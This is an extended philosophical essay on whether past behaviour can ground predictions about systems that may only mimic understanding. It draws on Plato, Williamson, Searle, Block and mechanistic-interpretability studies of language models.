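# Whether past behaviour can support predictions about a system that may not understand

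## The argument that prediction needs understanding

People predict one another largely from past conduct. A patient goes back to the doctor whose last diagnosis was right, and a bank looks at how an applicant repaid earlier loans. Such predictions seem safer when the person understands what they are doing, and philosophers since Plato have asked what understanding adds. The question now has practical importance because researchers disagree about whether computer systems that converse fluently understand anything. According to the argument from understanding, a system that only mimics understanding gives no basis for predicting what it will do later, however well it has done so far.

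Suppose two people, Ruth and Paul, staff a hospital telephone line and tell callers which medicines they can safely take together. For a year they answer the same questions, all correctly. Ruth understands pharmacology and works out her answers from how the body absorbs each drug and breaks it down. Paul has memorised a long list of questions and replies. Their track records, meaning everything an observer has seen them do and in what circumstances, are identical. An observer with only this behavioural evidence could not tell them apart.

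Paul's record looks as good as Ruth's for questions already on the list, but most people who learned the difference between them would make different forecasts for next year. If a new drug comes onto the market in March, Ruth can reason about it from what she knows about related drugs. Paul might recite the reply for a drug with a similar name, refuse to answer, or make something up.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, describe in general terms two agents with the same track record whose minds differ in ways that matter for novel cases. Observers usually see a small sample of past performance, mostly under routine conditions, and an ability that looks stable may fail when conditions change. A student can get a perfect score on familiar questions through rote learning, so a good examiner asks the student to explain a principle or to say what would happen if some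 detail were different.

### The four premises

The argument from understanding turns this ordinary caution into a much stronger claim. It concerns mimics, which are systems that behave like something that understands but produce that behaviour in a different way. Paul is a mimic, at least on the subject of drugs.

1. Understanding carries conduct over coherently to new cases.
2. A mimic's conduct comes from something other than understanding.
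3. Nothing else in a mimic would carry its conduct over.
4. Without something that carries conduct over, a track record gives no reason to expect any particular later conduct.

It follows that a mimic's track record gives no reason to expect any particular later conduct.

The four-premise form is a reconstruction. Plato, Queloz and Beckmann, and the computer scientist Walid Saba each defend something close to one or two of the premises, but none of them sets out all four or draws the conclusion in this form.

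Premises 2, 3 and 4 yield the conclusion about mimics on their own. Premise 1 explains why the conclusion doesn't apply to people who understand; without that premise, the argument might count equally against predicting Ruth. Premise 2 is true almost by definition, so the factual dispute is over whether a given system is a mimic. Premise 3 needs the most support, since it rules out memory, habit, a fixed rule and any mechanism not yet thought of. Premise 4 is a general claim about evidence, so if it holds for telephone staff, it also holds for planets.

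Premise 1 can also be made true by definition. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* that being reliable in a new situation is "the core of what understanding actually means". On this definition, an observer would have to establish that a system is reliable in new situations before crediting it with understanding, and so could not use its understanding as evidence of that reliability. Yet in an interview with the science writer Grace Huckins, *GPT-4 is all talk and not much understanding, says this AI expert*, Mitchell calls the question of whether a system understands practical, because it helps people work out whether the system will do well somewhere new. Understanding can serve as evidence in this way only if people can detect it separately from reliability. Queloz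 and Beckmann treat it as separate, as an inner organisation of the mind that explains why some abilities survive a change of conditions, and premise 1 is then a claim that could turn out false.

### The strong conclusion and the weak one

The strong conclusion is that a mimic's track record gives no basis for predicting its conduct. The weak conclusion is that the record gives less basis than the same record would for someone who understands, or gives none in new circumstances that differ from past ones in a way that could affect conduct. A prediction need not be certain under either conclusion; a track record supports it by giving good reason for a stated degree of confidence, such as 90%.

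The strong conclusion does not follow from the weak one, because premise 1 is about new cases, while premise 4 is about later conduct, much of which repeats old cases. When a caller next week repeats a question from Paul's list, Paul will answer from memory, so his record supports a confident prediction about that call. Anyone who wants the strong conclusion has to explain why memory is not enough to support such a prediction, and it is hard to see how they could.

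Real systems raise the same difficulty. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has produced structures for more than 200 million proteins, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are very accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that this record justifies people in believing the program's next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation. He adds that perhaps one could say AlphaFold 2 understands protein folding. A defender of the argument could reply that the program is therefore not a mimic, but Beisbart's justification rests on the program's record and does not depend on whether it understands.

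The weak conclusion has much better support. Queloz and Beckmann hold that past performance has limited value for predicting future success, and they recommend probing for understanding as well as tracking performance. That advice makes sense only if past performance has some predictive value. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues formally that, if an AI system is assumed to be competent, its past behaviour narrows the range of its possible future behaviour but does not fully determine it.

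### Being predictable and being competent

A system is predictable if an observer can tell what it will do, whether or not it does it well. It is competent if it gets things right across a stated range of cases. A clock stopped at ten past four is fully predictable without being competent at telling the time. An observer can say what it will show at noon next Tuesday, and that it will be wrong. Since the clock understands nothing, prediction as such does not require the system to understand. The example does not refute premise 3, because the clock does not mimic anyone.

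*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) separates performance from predictability with six imaginary self-driving systems. All six have the same expected performance, 62.5 percent, over trips that vary in how winding the road is and how thick the fog is. A simple curve based only on how winding the road is predicts system A's success quite well, and one based only on fog does so for B. A forecaster needs both features for C and D, and would need something more complicated for E and F, if those systems follow any pattern at all. Someone planning a trip in clear weather can check how B performs without fog, but can do very little with F's average.

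The paper also distinguishes between predicting a system's exact words and predicting their broad features. A company that commissions a marketing speech from an AI system may want wording that surprises it, but it still needs to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline and avoid giving offence. "Any particular later conduct", in premise 4, could mean either, and a record may be useless for predicting the exact words but quite good for predicting a broad feature.

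In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observed times and distances, while EQUATION uses the formula *d* = 0.5 × *g* × *t*², where *d* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP is right 83 percent of the time and EQUATION 76 percent, although LOOK-UP has no grasp of the law. LOOK-UP does better because its stored observations reflect air friction, which the formula ignores. Chen and colleagues connect LOOK-UP with older worries about rote memory and with John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions.

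Suppose LOOK-UP's table has entries only for whole seconds, and the programmer has set it to use the nearest lower entry for times in between. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, but LOOK-UP gives its entry for 2 seconds, about 19.6 metres. Anyone who knew the fallback rule could have predicted this large error almost exactly. A tester who had tried only whole seconds would have seen no sign of it in the results.

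The phrase "carry its conduct over" has two readings, and the argument works only if premises 3 and 4 both hold on the same one. The phrase could mean that the system goes on getting things right. Premise 3 is then fairly plausible for LOOK-UP, but premise 4 fails, because an observer can have excellent reason to expect a particular wrong answer. It could also mean that the system goes on in some regular way, right or wrong. Premise 4 then looks much more plausible, but premise 3 looks much less so, because a crude fallback rule is enough to make a system regular.

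Some accounts of understanding make it easy to confuse the predictions an agent makes with predictions about the agent. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defines understanding a property of a system as being able to make predictions about it that are due neither to luck nor to rote memorisation. These are the agent's own predictions, about planets or proteins for example, so meeting the definition does not settle whether anyone else can predict the agent.

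### Plato's runaway statues

The argument has a precursor in Plato's *Meno* (97a–98a). Socrates thinks he and Meno were wrong to agree that only knowledge can guide action rightly. He says that a man who knows the road to Larissa will lead others there, but so will a man who has never been there and only has a true opinion about which road it is. Meno objects that the man with knowledge will always find the way and the other only sometimes. Socrates answers that the second man will also always be right, as long as he keeps his true opinion. Meno then wonders why anyone should prize knowledge more than true opinion.

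Socrates replies by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, the legendary sculptor whose works could move and would run away unless their owner tied them down. True opinions are good to have while they last, but they "do not care to stay for long", and they are worth little until someone ties them down with "causal reasoning" (W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation). The translation in Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation*, a handout for an MIT philosophy course, has "an account of the reason why". Once tied down, opinions become knowledge and stay in place.

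The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* applies the reply to the example of the road to Larissa. If the road seems at first to head the wrong way, a traveller with only a true opinion may lose confidence and turn back, while one who knows the way is less likely to be troubled. This is close to premise 1, in that knowledge keeps people's conduct steady when circumstances differ from what they expected.

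Socrates' argument falls far short of the strong conclusion. He is explaining why knowledge is worth having, not how a bystander should predict a traveller's movements, and he insists that true opinion guides action just as well for as long as a person retains it. A little later he says that Themistocles and other Athenian statesmen governed their cities by good opinion and not by wisdom. He groups them with soothsayers, as men who, "having no understanding, yet succeed in many a great deed and word".

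Later philosophers have doubted even the claim about stability. The main objection, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value*, is that a dogmatist can cling to an unsupported belief despite good evidence against it. Such a belief may outlast knowledge, because people who believe for good reasons tend to change their minds when the reasons fail. Timothy Williamson, whom the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The value of knowledge* presents as a recent defender of Plato's answer, argued in 2000 that knowledge is the more stable of the two. One way to defend that view is to restrict it to people whose faculties work properly. Critics respond that a healthy mind might well contain a mechanism that turns any sudden noise into a firm belief that a predator is near. Most of those beliefs would be false, but the mechanism would still help its owner survive.

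The dogmatist matters more to the argument from understanding than whether Plato's theory is right, because a stubborn person keeps acting the same way when circumstances change. An observer who knows that a traveller will never abandon the left-hand road can predict the left turn with great confidence, even when a flood has washed the road away.

### Language models and the modern version

Today the argument mostly concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a large network of simple calculations with adjustable numerical settings, trained to continue text. During training it repeatedly predicts a missing piece of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the settings to improve its predictions. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion settings. Developers usually train the network further to act as an assistant or an agent, and they may also connect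 it to a search engine or other tools. A model can behave quite differently with tools than without them, so its track record in one case is only indirect evidence of how it will behave in the other.

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) report that the field was evenly split at the time. Of 480 language researchers who answered a survey, 51 percent agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer treat brittleness, meaning unpredictable errors and poor performance outside familiar conditions, as a key sign that understanding is missing.

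One example used to support this argument shows how a good record can mislead. BERT, an early language model, took a test of argument comprehension in which it had to choose which of two statements fitted a short argument. It scored close to human level. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", made the right answer easier to guess. When they altered the test so that those words no longer helped, BERT did roughly as well as random guessing. Nobody could have seen from the original scores that BERT depended on these words, but someone who knew it did could have predicted the drop.

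*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on the use of these systems in economics, attributes many bad forecasts to the assumption that a model that does very well on a school chemistry exam will, like a person, handle many other chemistry tasks. The paper collects cases where that kind of inference failed. Models answered multiple-choice questions correctly but went wrong when someone shuffled the options, or wrote working programs when list positions counted from zero but failed when they counted from one. These findings come from studies published in 2024 on models that have since been overtaken. They support the weak conclusion, and they suggest that forecasts fail partly because people expect models to make the same errors as humans. An observer who learned the model's own pattern of errors might predict its behaviour much better.

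Walid Saba makes a stronger claim in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published in Communications of the ACM and written when o1 was OpenAI's newest model. Saba imagines two robots that must evaluate 3 × (5 + 2). AG1 has a model of how addition and multiplication work and computes the answer, 21. AG2 has learned from many examples and, in effect, looks up the most similar stored case. AG1 can handle any arithmetical expression, but Saba says AG2 "will always fail" on expressions unlike those in its training data. He concludes that "true generalization requires fully understanding the model/the theory". He thinks neural networks cannot meet this requirement, even with more data or larger networks, because their design gives them no way to reason with abstract symbols and variables.

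Saba denies that a system like AG2 can get new cases right, but he does not deny that an observer can predict what it will do. His claim that such a system "will always fail" is itself a confident prediction about a system that, by his account, understands nothing. He bases this prediction on AG2's design rather than its track record, so it does not count against premise 4. But it does mean that an observer may still be able to predict what a system will do when the system lacks understanding.

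Recent results count against Saba's claim that these systems "will never be able to perform high-level reasoning". Beisbart reports that a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and that in 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down. Disputes about the discovery remain, but the agents had no published solution to look up. Saba could keep the general principle by granting that such systems understand mathematics, but he would then have to give up his account of what neural networks cannot do. Alternatively, statistical correlations on a vast enough scale could produce abilities equivalent to human understanding, which Mitchell and Krakauer call "competence without comprehension",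 after the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They raised this possibility as an open question in 2022. If correlations could produce such abilities, premise 3 would be false even on the reading that favours it.

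## What understanding is and how it could keep conduct consistent

Premise 1 of the argument from understanding is that understanding extends a system's conduct coherently to new cases. Whether it does depends on what understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that. Many start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together. Chen and colleagues sort the more precise versions of this idea into two core accounts, one based on what a system has inside it and the other on what it can do. Some philosophers add a requirement about the system's history or its conscious experience. Chen and colleagues don't choose among these views, but a defender of premise 1 has to, because only some of them describe anything that could keep conduct consistent.

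Conduct can change and still be consistent. Ruth, who understands pharmacology, tells different callers different things and gives new advice when a new drug appears. She is consistent because she works out every answer from the same facts about how the body handles drugs. Her advice changes only when those facts make a difference.

### Inner models, abilities, history and experience

On a model-based account, a system understands something if it has the right internal representations or procedures. The usual candidate is a world model, an internal representation that preserves how the parts of some domain depend on one another and that guides behaviour. A world model of an epidemic, for example, would preserve the relations between people who might infect one another. A world model could easily make conduct consistent, because if the same representation guides the system in old and new cases,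 and the new cases share the structure of the old ones, the system should treat them alike.

But the representation has to guide behaviour. Chen and colleagues imagine someone whose brain encodes information corresponding to Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies the law. We might hesitate to say that this person understands it, and finding the encoding in a brain scan would not by itself justify predicting correct answers.

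On an ability-based account, understanding is the performance itself. Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on language suggest that people understand the word "bottle" when they can use it appropriately in different contexts, whatever is going on in their heads. An ability to handle new cases guarantees success in those cases but doesn't explain it. It is also hard to tell from a finite set of performances which ability a system has. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes an experiment in which Gary Marcus used only even numbers to train a small neural network to return whatever number it received. The network did well on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsensical results for odd ones. A tester who had tried only even numbers might have concluded that it could copy numbers in general.

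A requirement about history concerns how a system acquired its model or ability. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. It has never met another patient, Alex B, but she is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Chen and colleagues note that some people will want to say the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B. Yet if Alex B came in tomorrow and said what Alex would have said, the therapist would respond in the same way. Once the internal state is fixed, history makes no further difference to conduct. History can still be useful evidence about that state, as when someone learns that Ruth studied pharmacology and Paul memorised a list.

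Conscious experience raises a similar issue. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter lacks the experience of love, not a definition of it. Perhaps only someone who has been in love can form a good inner model of it. If so, as Chen and colleagues suggest, the experience helps to cause the understanding, but the understanding consists of the resulting model. A feeling of understanding alone would be a poor basis for prediction, since people often have the feeling without understanding.

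Premise 1 is therefore strongest on the model-based account. History and experience may explain how a person acquired a good inner model, but the model itself would keep their conduct coherent when circumstances change.

### What would happen if things were different

The philosopher James Woodward has made the idea of seeing how things hang together more precise. According to Chen and colleagues, he takes it to mean being able to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" Someone who understands a system can say how changing one part would affect the others, and which parts would stay the same.

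Correct prediction does not require this ability. *Explanation*, Woodward's survey of theories of explanation, discusses Wesley Salmon's barometer example. Low atmospheric pressure causes both the low reading and the storm that follows, and the reading has no effect on the weather. A person who has noticed only that storms follow low readings could forecast quite well on ordinary days. But if a child pushes the needle down, this person will expect a storm, while a meteorologist who saw what the child did will not.

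Another of Salmon's examples concerns John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Anyone who knows that no man who takes the pills becomes pregnant can predict Jones's case correctly. But someone who thought the pills were the reason would expect Jones to be at risk if he stopped taking them.

These cases show how understanding could matter in new circumstances even when it made no difference before. Under routine conditions, the needle and the pressure move together, so a forecaster can rely on either. In new circumstances, one can move without the other. Woodward points out that the statistics would look the same if the reading caused the pressure and the pressure caused the storm. The two forecasters' track records might therefore match for years, and no one could tell from a longer list of ordinary readings which of them had the causes right.

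The person who watches the needle is still easy to predict, however, because an observer need only look at the needle. To predict what the meteorologist will say, the observer has to know some meteorology, or else settle for predicting that the forecast will probably be right. Similarly, a hospital manager who knows nothing about drugs can be confident that Ruth's advice on a new medicine will be sound without having any idea what it will be. Knowing that someone understands a subject lets an observer predict that their answers will probably be right, but the observer can predict what those answers will be only by working them out.

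### A table and a formula

The model-based and ability-based accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same programs. Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept that LOOK-UP, the table of observed falls, scores 83 percent and EQUATION, the formula, scores 76 percent, but disagree about what the scores show. Dr Benchmark thinks performance at least partly constitutes understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode thinks scores are only indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because its formula represents how distance depends on time.

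Chen and colleagues propose a further test, asking about a fall time that isn't in the table. Suppose LOOK-UP holds entries for falls of 1, 2 and 4 seconds: 4.9, 19.6 and 78.4 metres. These figures leave out air friction to keep the comparison simple, so they match the formula exactly. A user then asks about a fall of 3 seconds. If the programmer has set LOOK-UP to average the entries on either side, it will give 49.0 metres. EQUATION will give 44.1 metres, which is correct for a fall without air.

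The two programs had identical records until then, and the difference between them appeared only in a new case. So far, this is just what premise 1 would lead us to expect. But averaging is as predictable as the earlier rule of using the nearest lower entry, and an observer who knows the table can even work out the size of the error. For a time halfway between two entries, *t*₁ and *t*₂, the average is too high by

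0.5 × *g* × ((*t*₂ − *t*₁) / 2)².

With entries at 2 and 4 seconds, and *g* at 9.8 metres per second squared, the excess at the midpoint is 4.9 metres. With entries at 4 and 8 seconds, it would be 19.6 metres. Wider gaps in its table make LOOK-UP less accurate but no harder to predict.

EQUATION does have one advantage for an observer, which is that there is less to learn about it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* expresses this idea with a measure called minimum description length. Let *D* be a body of data and *H* a hypothesis about it. The hypothesis captures a pattern only if

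*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*),

where *L*(*H*) is the length of the shortest description of the hypothesis, *L*(*D* | *H*) is the length of whatever it leaves unexplained, and *L*(*D*) is the length of a plain list of the data. A table of a thousand falls needs a thousand entries, whereas the formula takes one line however many falls it covers. An observer who works out the formula from a few answers can predict all the rest. With LOOK-UP, they have to learn the entries one at a time and then find out separately what happens in the gaps.

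A short description isn't enough for understanding, though. An image classifier may use a compact but wrong rule, such as identifying animals by the backgrounds of the photographs. A program that answered "10 metres" to every question would be simpler and even more predictable than EQUATION. For competence, the rule also has to match how things actually depend on one another.

EQUATION's rule matches only part of the way things fall. It predicts how far an object would fall in a longer time, but it leaves out air resistance, so it gives 44.1 metres for both a feather and a cannonball. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* treats understanding as a matter of degree for this sort of reason. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict the position of Mars by interpolating between recorded positions, much as LOOK-UP does. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an elliptical orbit,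 and Isaac Newton derived the ellipse from a law of gravitation that also covers cannonballs. Even tacit understanding has limits of this kind. A physicist who can catch a ball thrown a little faster than usual would probably miss it on the Moon.

Premise 1 should therefore say that understanding keeps conduct consistent in new cases that the agent's model covers. This is a weaker claim, and to use it the observer must know whether the model covers the case at hand. For a system that understands falling objects, the observer must also know whether the next object is one the model may not cover, such as a feather.

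### The burglar who knows

Timothy Williamson offers the best case for thinking that a firmer grasp makes conduct more predictable. In his example, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although he risks discovery by staying so long. Williamson thinks the best explanation is that the burglar knew, when he entered, that there was a diamond in the house. Saying only that he believed this and was right would explain his persistence less well.

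In *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, Logins quotes Williamson's reasoning in full. Suppose the burglar relies on a tip that the diamond is under the bed, but the only diamond in the house is in a drawer. His belief that there is a diamond in the house is true, but it rests on a falsehood. Once he has looked under the bed, he will very likely give up and leave. A burglar who knows there is a diamond in the house does not depend on a false premise in this way. Williamson concludes that, given suitable background conditions, a burglar who knows is more likely to search all night than one who merely has a true belief.

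Suppose a burglar who knows has a 90 percent chance of staying until morning. A burglar with the false tip has an 80 percent chance of looking under the bed early on. If he looks, his chance of staying all night drops to 10 percent; if he doesn't, it remains 90 percent. His overall chance of staying is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 26 percent. Finding out at dusk whether a burglar knows would therefore help predict how long he will stay.

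In a companion example from Williamson, a visitor knocks and the person at home stays quiet. Williamson says the visitor is more likely to take offence if he knows that someone is in than if he merely has a true belief that someone is, because he may give up a mere belief when no one answers. Magnus and Cohen (2003) reply in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation* that a true belief which will survive scrutiny predicts offence just as well as knowledge, and might even predict it better, since people can forget what they know.

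Logins thinks this reply faces a dilemma. If a belief that will survive scrutiny is just a stubborn one, it won't explain the many cases in which the person who knows isn't stubborn. If it is a belief that would stand up to anything future inquiry might reveal, it begins to look like knowledge. This dilemma may be enough to defend knowledge as a real cause of action, as Logins wants, but it doesn't much help the argument from understanding. A stubborn burglar, like the dogmatist in the objection to Plato, would keep searching after finding nothing under the bed, so well-founded belief is not the only thing that can keep conduct consistent.

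Bernard Molyneux, whose objection Logins also discusses, varies the case in two ways. In one, an exact physical duplicate replaces the burglar just before he reaches the house. The duplicate has the same brain states but, Molyneux argues, no knowledge of this particular house. In the other, someone removes the diamond shortly before the burglar arrives, so he can no longer know that it is there. In both, the search goes on all night. Logins replies that knowledge can explain the original burglar's behaviour without explaining every similar action. That is a reasonable point about explanation, but an observer would predict the same all-night search in all three cases and be right each time.

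Another critic, Jens Kipper, argues that the search correlates more closely with a belief that lasts all night than with the knowledge the burglar had on entering. Logins objects that a state can accompany an action without causing it. Someone who walks around the office all afternoon may be digesting lunch throughout, but the digestion doesn't explain the walking. Kipper's proposal is also hard to use for prediction, because nobody can observe at dusk that a belief will last until dawn. A forecaster needs some present sign that it will, and good grounds for the belief are such a sign.

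The burglar example therefore supports a limited version of premise 1. An agent with a well-founded grasp of the facts is more likely to stay on course after discoveries that would change a badly informed agent's conduct, although that grasp can also give it good reasons to change course. An observer who knows about the false tip can still predict that the ill-informed burglar will leave early, and can be 90 percent confident of this once the burglar has looked under the bed.

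### The circularity objection

Suppose Dr Benchmark accepts the 3-second test and decides that understanding is the ability to handle new cases. By this definition, EQUATION understands falling objects and LOOK-UP does not. Dr Benchmark then predicts that LOOK-UP will go wrong on other times missing from its table, because it doesn't understand. The prediction may well be correct, but the reason only repeats it, since "it doesn't understand" here just means that it doesn't handle new cases.

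This is the circularity objection. Premise 1 becomes true by definition, as it does under Mitchell's definition of understanding as reliability in new situations, so it can't support a forecast.

The problem arises for more formal definitions too. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* requires a system that understands a property to keep predicting it correctly when irrelevant features change. In symbols,

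*p̂*(*S*, *ω*) ≈ *p̂*(*S*, *π*(*ω*)),

where *p̂*(*S*, *ω*) is what system *S* predicts about situation *ω*, and *π* is a change that should not affect the right answer. A system that recognises dogs, for example, should still recognise a dog when the lawn behind it becomes snow. This is a sensible test of whether a system has merely memorised its examples. But if passing the test is part of what understanding means, a critic can't first declare that the system doesn't understand dogs and then cite this as a reason to expect trouble with snow.

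One way to answer the objection is to use a system's behaviour under some changes to predict its behaviour under others. If it recognises dogs on grass, on snow and at night, it may well recognise them in the rain. This is a real forecast that could turn out wrong, but it rests entirely on past behaviour in varied conditions. The defender therefore has to allow that a track record can support predictions about new circumstances before anyone has settled whether the system understands. And if a varied record can reveal understanding, it is hard to see why it couldn't also reveal a habit or a fallback rule.

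The model-based account offers a better answer. Chen and colleagues stress the difference between what constitutes understanding and what is evidence for it, and on this account the two are separate. An investigator could examine EQUATION's code, find the formula, and predict its answer for 3 seconds without ever asking it about a missing time. Premise 1 is then the factual claim that systems with inner models of the right kind tend to handle new cases well.

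Chen and colleagues ask whether requiring the inner model to guide behaviour indirectly reintroduces the ability-based account. To some extent it does, because an inner model that made no difference to behaviour wouldn't count. But an investigator can check that a representation guides behaviour by altering it and watching what the system does, even in a familiar case. Passing this check requires much less than succeeding in unfamiliar cases. The objection therefore defeats premise 1 on the ability-based account but not on the model-based one, where the premise's truth depends on what investigators find inside real systems.

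### Three tiers of understanding in language models

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, bring together many investigations from mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out what computations a neural network performs. They distinguish three tiers of understanding. Each tier has its own kind of inner organisation and could keep conduct consistent across a different kind of change.

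Conceptual understanding, the lowest tier, connects the different ways the same thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages. When the researchers raised the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge, so the pattern influenced the model's answers. Such a pattern helps explain why a model might give the same answer when a question is reworded or translated.

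The middle tier, which Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts and can track facts that change. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it the board or the rules. The researchers withheld from training every game that began with one opening move, a quarter of the game tree, but the model still produced legal moves in those games. They also trained separate programs to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, which showed that the model represented the board. When they changed this representation so that a black disc became white, the model chose moves that were legal only in the altered position.

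A system has principled understanding, the highest tier, when it replaces a collection of separate facts with a compact procedure. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers around a circle of 113 steps, much as people add hours on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 makes 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

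Nanda and colleagues then worked out what had changed. The network had begun to treat each number as an angle and to add the angles with rules from trigonometry, such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

Going round the circle handles the remainder, because an angle of 370 degrees points the same way as one of 10 degrees. The network did this at five frequencies and combined the results, so only the correct answer scored highly at all five.

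This experiment is strong evidence for the model-based version of premise 1. The network answered every training example correctly both before and after the change, but it could handle new sums only afterwards. An observer who saw only those training answers could not have told the two stages apart, but one who looked inside the network could have predicted the difference. The new procedure is still limited, because training fixed the size of the circle and the network cannot compute sums on a circle of 100 steps. Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of understanding crystallised, in contrast to a fluid ability to work out a new principle when a new kind of problem comes up.

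### Several mechanisms at once

A network that has acquired a general procedure may not rely on it alone from then on. Beckmann and Queloz report that language models typically run several different mechanisms in parallel, including memorised text, shallow shortcuts and general procedures, and that their combined effect produces the answer. When one model from the Claude 3.5 family added 36 and 59, one mechanism put the total at around 92, others worked out its final digits, and together they gave 95. Beckmann and Queloz compare this arrangement to "a gigantic committee of drastically varying expertise".

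A system can have many mechanisms and still be consistent. In the addition example, each mechanism supplies what the others lack, and the answer is right. Inconsistency can arise when the general procedure and a shortcut favour different answers. In familiar cases they usually agree, so the track record looks as if a single reliable method had produced it.

In experiments on logical reasoning, researchers found a mechanism in language models that correctly processed the form of an argument, whatever its content. Other mechanisms responded to whether the content was plausible, and these could override the first when they conflicted with it. The models readily accepted a valid argument that apples are fruits. They were less likely to accept an equally valid argument that some apples are institutions, based on the premises that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions.

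Othello-GPT may do something similar. Its reliance on the board representation seems to weaken in the last moves of a game, and the researchers who noticed this suspect that simpler rules of thumb become good enough when few squares are left. Even in the network that learned to add around a circle, the new procedure did not take full effect at once. Nanda and colleagues switched off different parts of the network during training and found that the general procedure formed first, and that performance on new sums peaked only later, as the memorised answers faded.

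The mixture can be analysed. Merullo and colleagues measured which of a model's numerical settings mattered across many inputs and which mattered for only a few. When they removed the second group, the model became much worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that broad success cannot show whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or on many shortcuts, and that whatever understanding it has cannot support the trust we place in more orderly minds. They grant that people use shortcuts too, but think people have a distinctive ability to notice and override them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* similarly describes neural networks in general as having a real but "fractured" understanding, made up of pieces that each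 work well in a limited area. The evidence shows that a system can contain the right inner model and still act on something else, though much of that evidence comes from small networks or from language models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer models may work differently.

For premise 1, this means that understanding keeps conduct consistent only where it controls what the system does. Finding the mechanism for logical form would not be enough to predict that a language model will accept the argument about apples and institutions. An observer would also need to know how strongly the model responds to implausible content, and could then predict both its sound judgement about fruit and its poor one about institutions.

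## What it means to mimic understanding

Premise 2, that a mimic's conduct comes from something other than understanding, leaves open what that something is. Paul relies on his memorised list, but another mimic might follow a rule book or watch the face of the person asking. These methods fail in different situations, if they fail at all, so an observer who learns only that a system is a mimic knows very little about what it will do next.

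### Mimics that never slip

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (John Searle, 1980) gives philosophy's best-known example of mimicked understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, and people outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing. He uses a rule book in English to look up which marks to send back, recognising the marks only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the sheets contain stories and questions about the stories, or that he is sending back answers. Searle supposes that the rules are so good, and the man so practised, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The man does everything a computer running the same program would do, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

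Many critics reply that the whole system of man, book and paper understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the book, becoming the whole system himself, and still understand nothing. Both sides assume that the answers are faultless. Searle's argument depends on this because he wants to show that the behaviour could be exactly the same without understanding. In one of the stories, a customer's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If someone asks in Chinese whether the customer ate the hamburger, we can predict that the answer from the room will be no.

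Ned Block's look-up machine, from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is cruder. Block imagines programmers listing every typed conversation that could fit into an hour and in which the machine's replies are all sensible. To decide what is sensible, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line from it. Block thinks the machine has no more intelligence than a toaster, even though it could pass for a person for the full hour.

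Anyone who knew Aunt Bertha well could predict the machine's replies about as well as they could predict hers. The machine's table of replies covers only an hour, and what the machine does after that depends on what the programmers arranged.

Searle and Block stipulate that their mimics behave perfectly, so their examples cannot show whether a real system without understanding would be reliable or unpredictable. Block's machine could not exist, because its table of stored conversations would be too large. If the judge has twenty turns and can choose from 1,000 sensible remarks at each, the table needs 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, even with only one stored reply to each remark. That is about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth.

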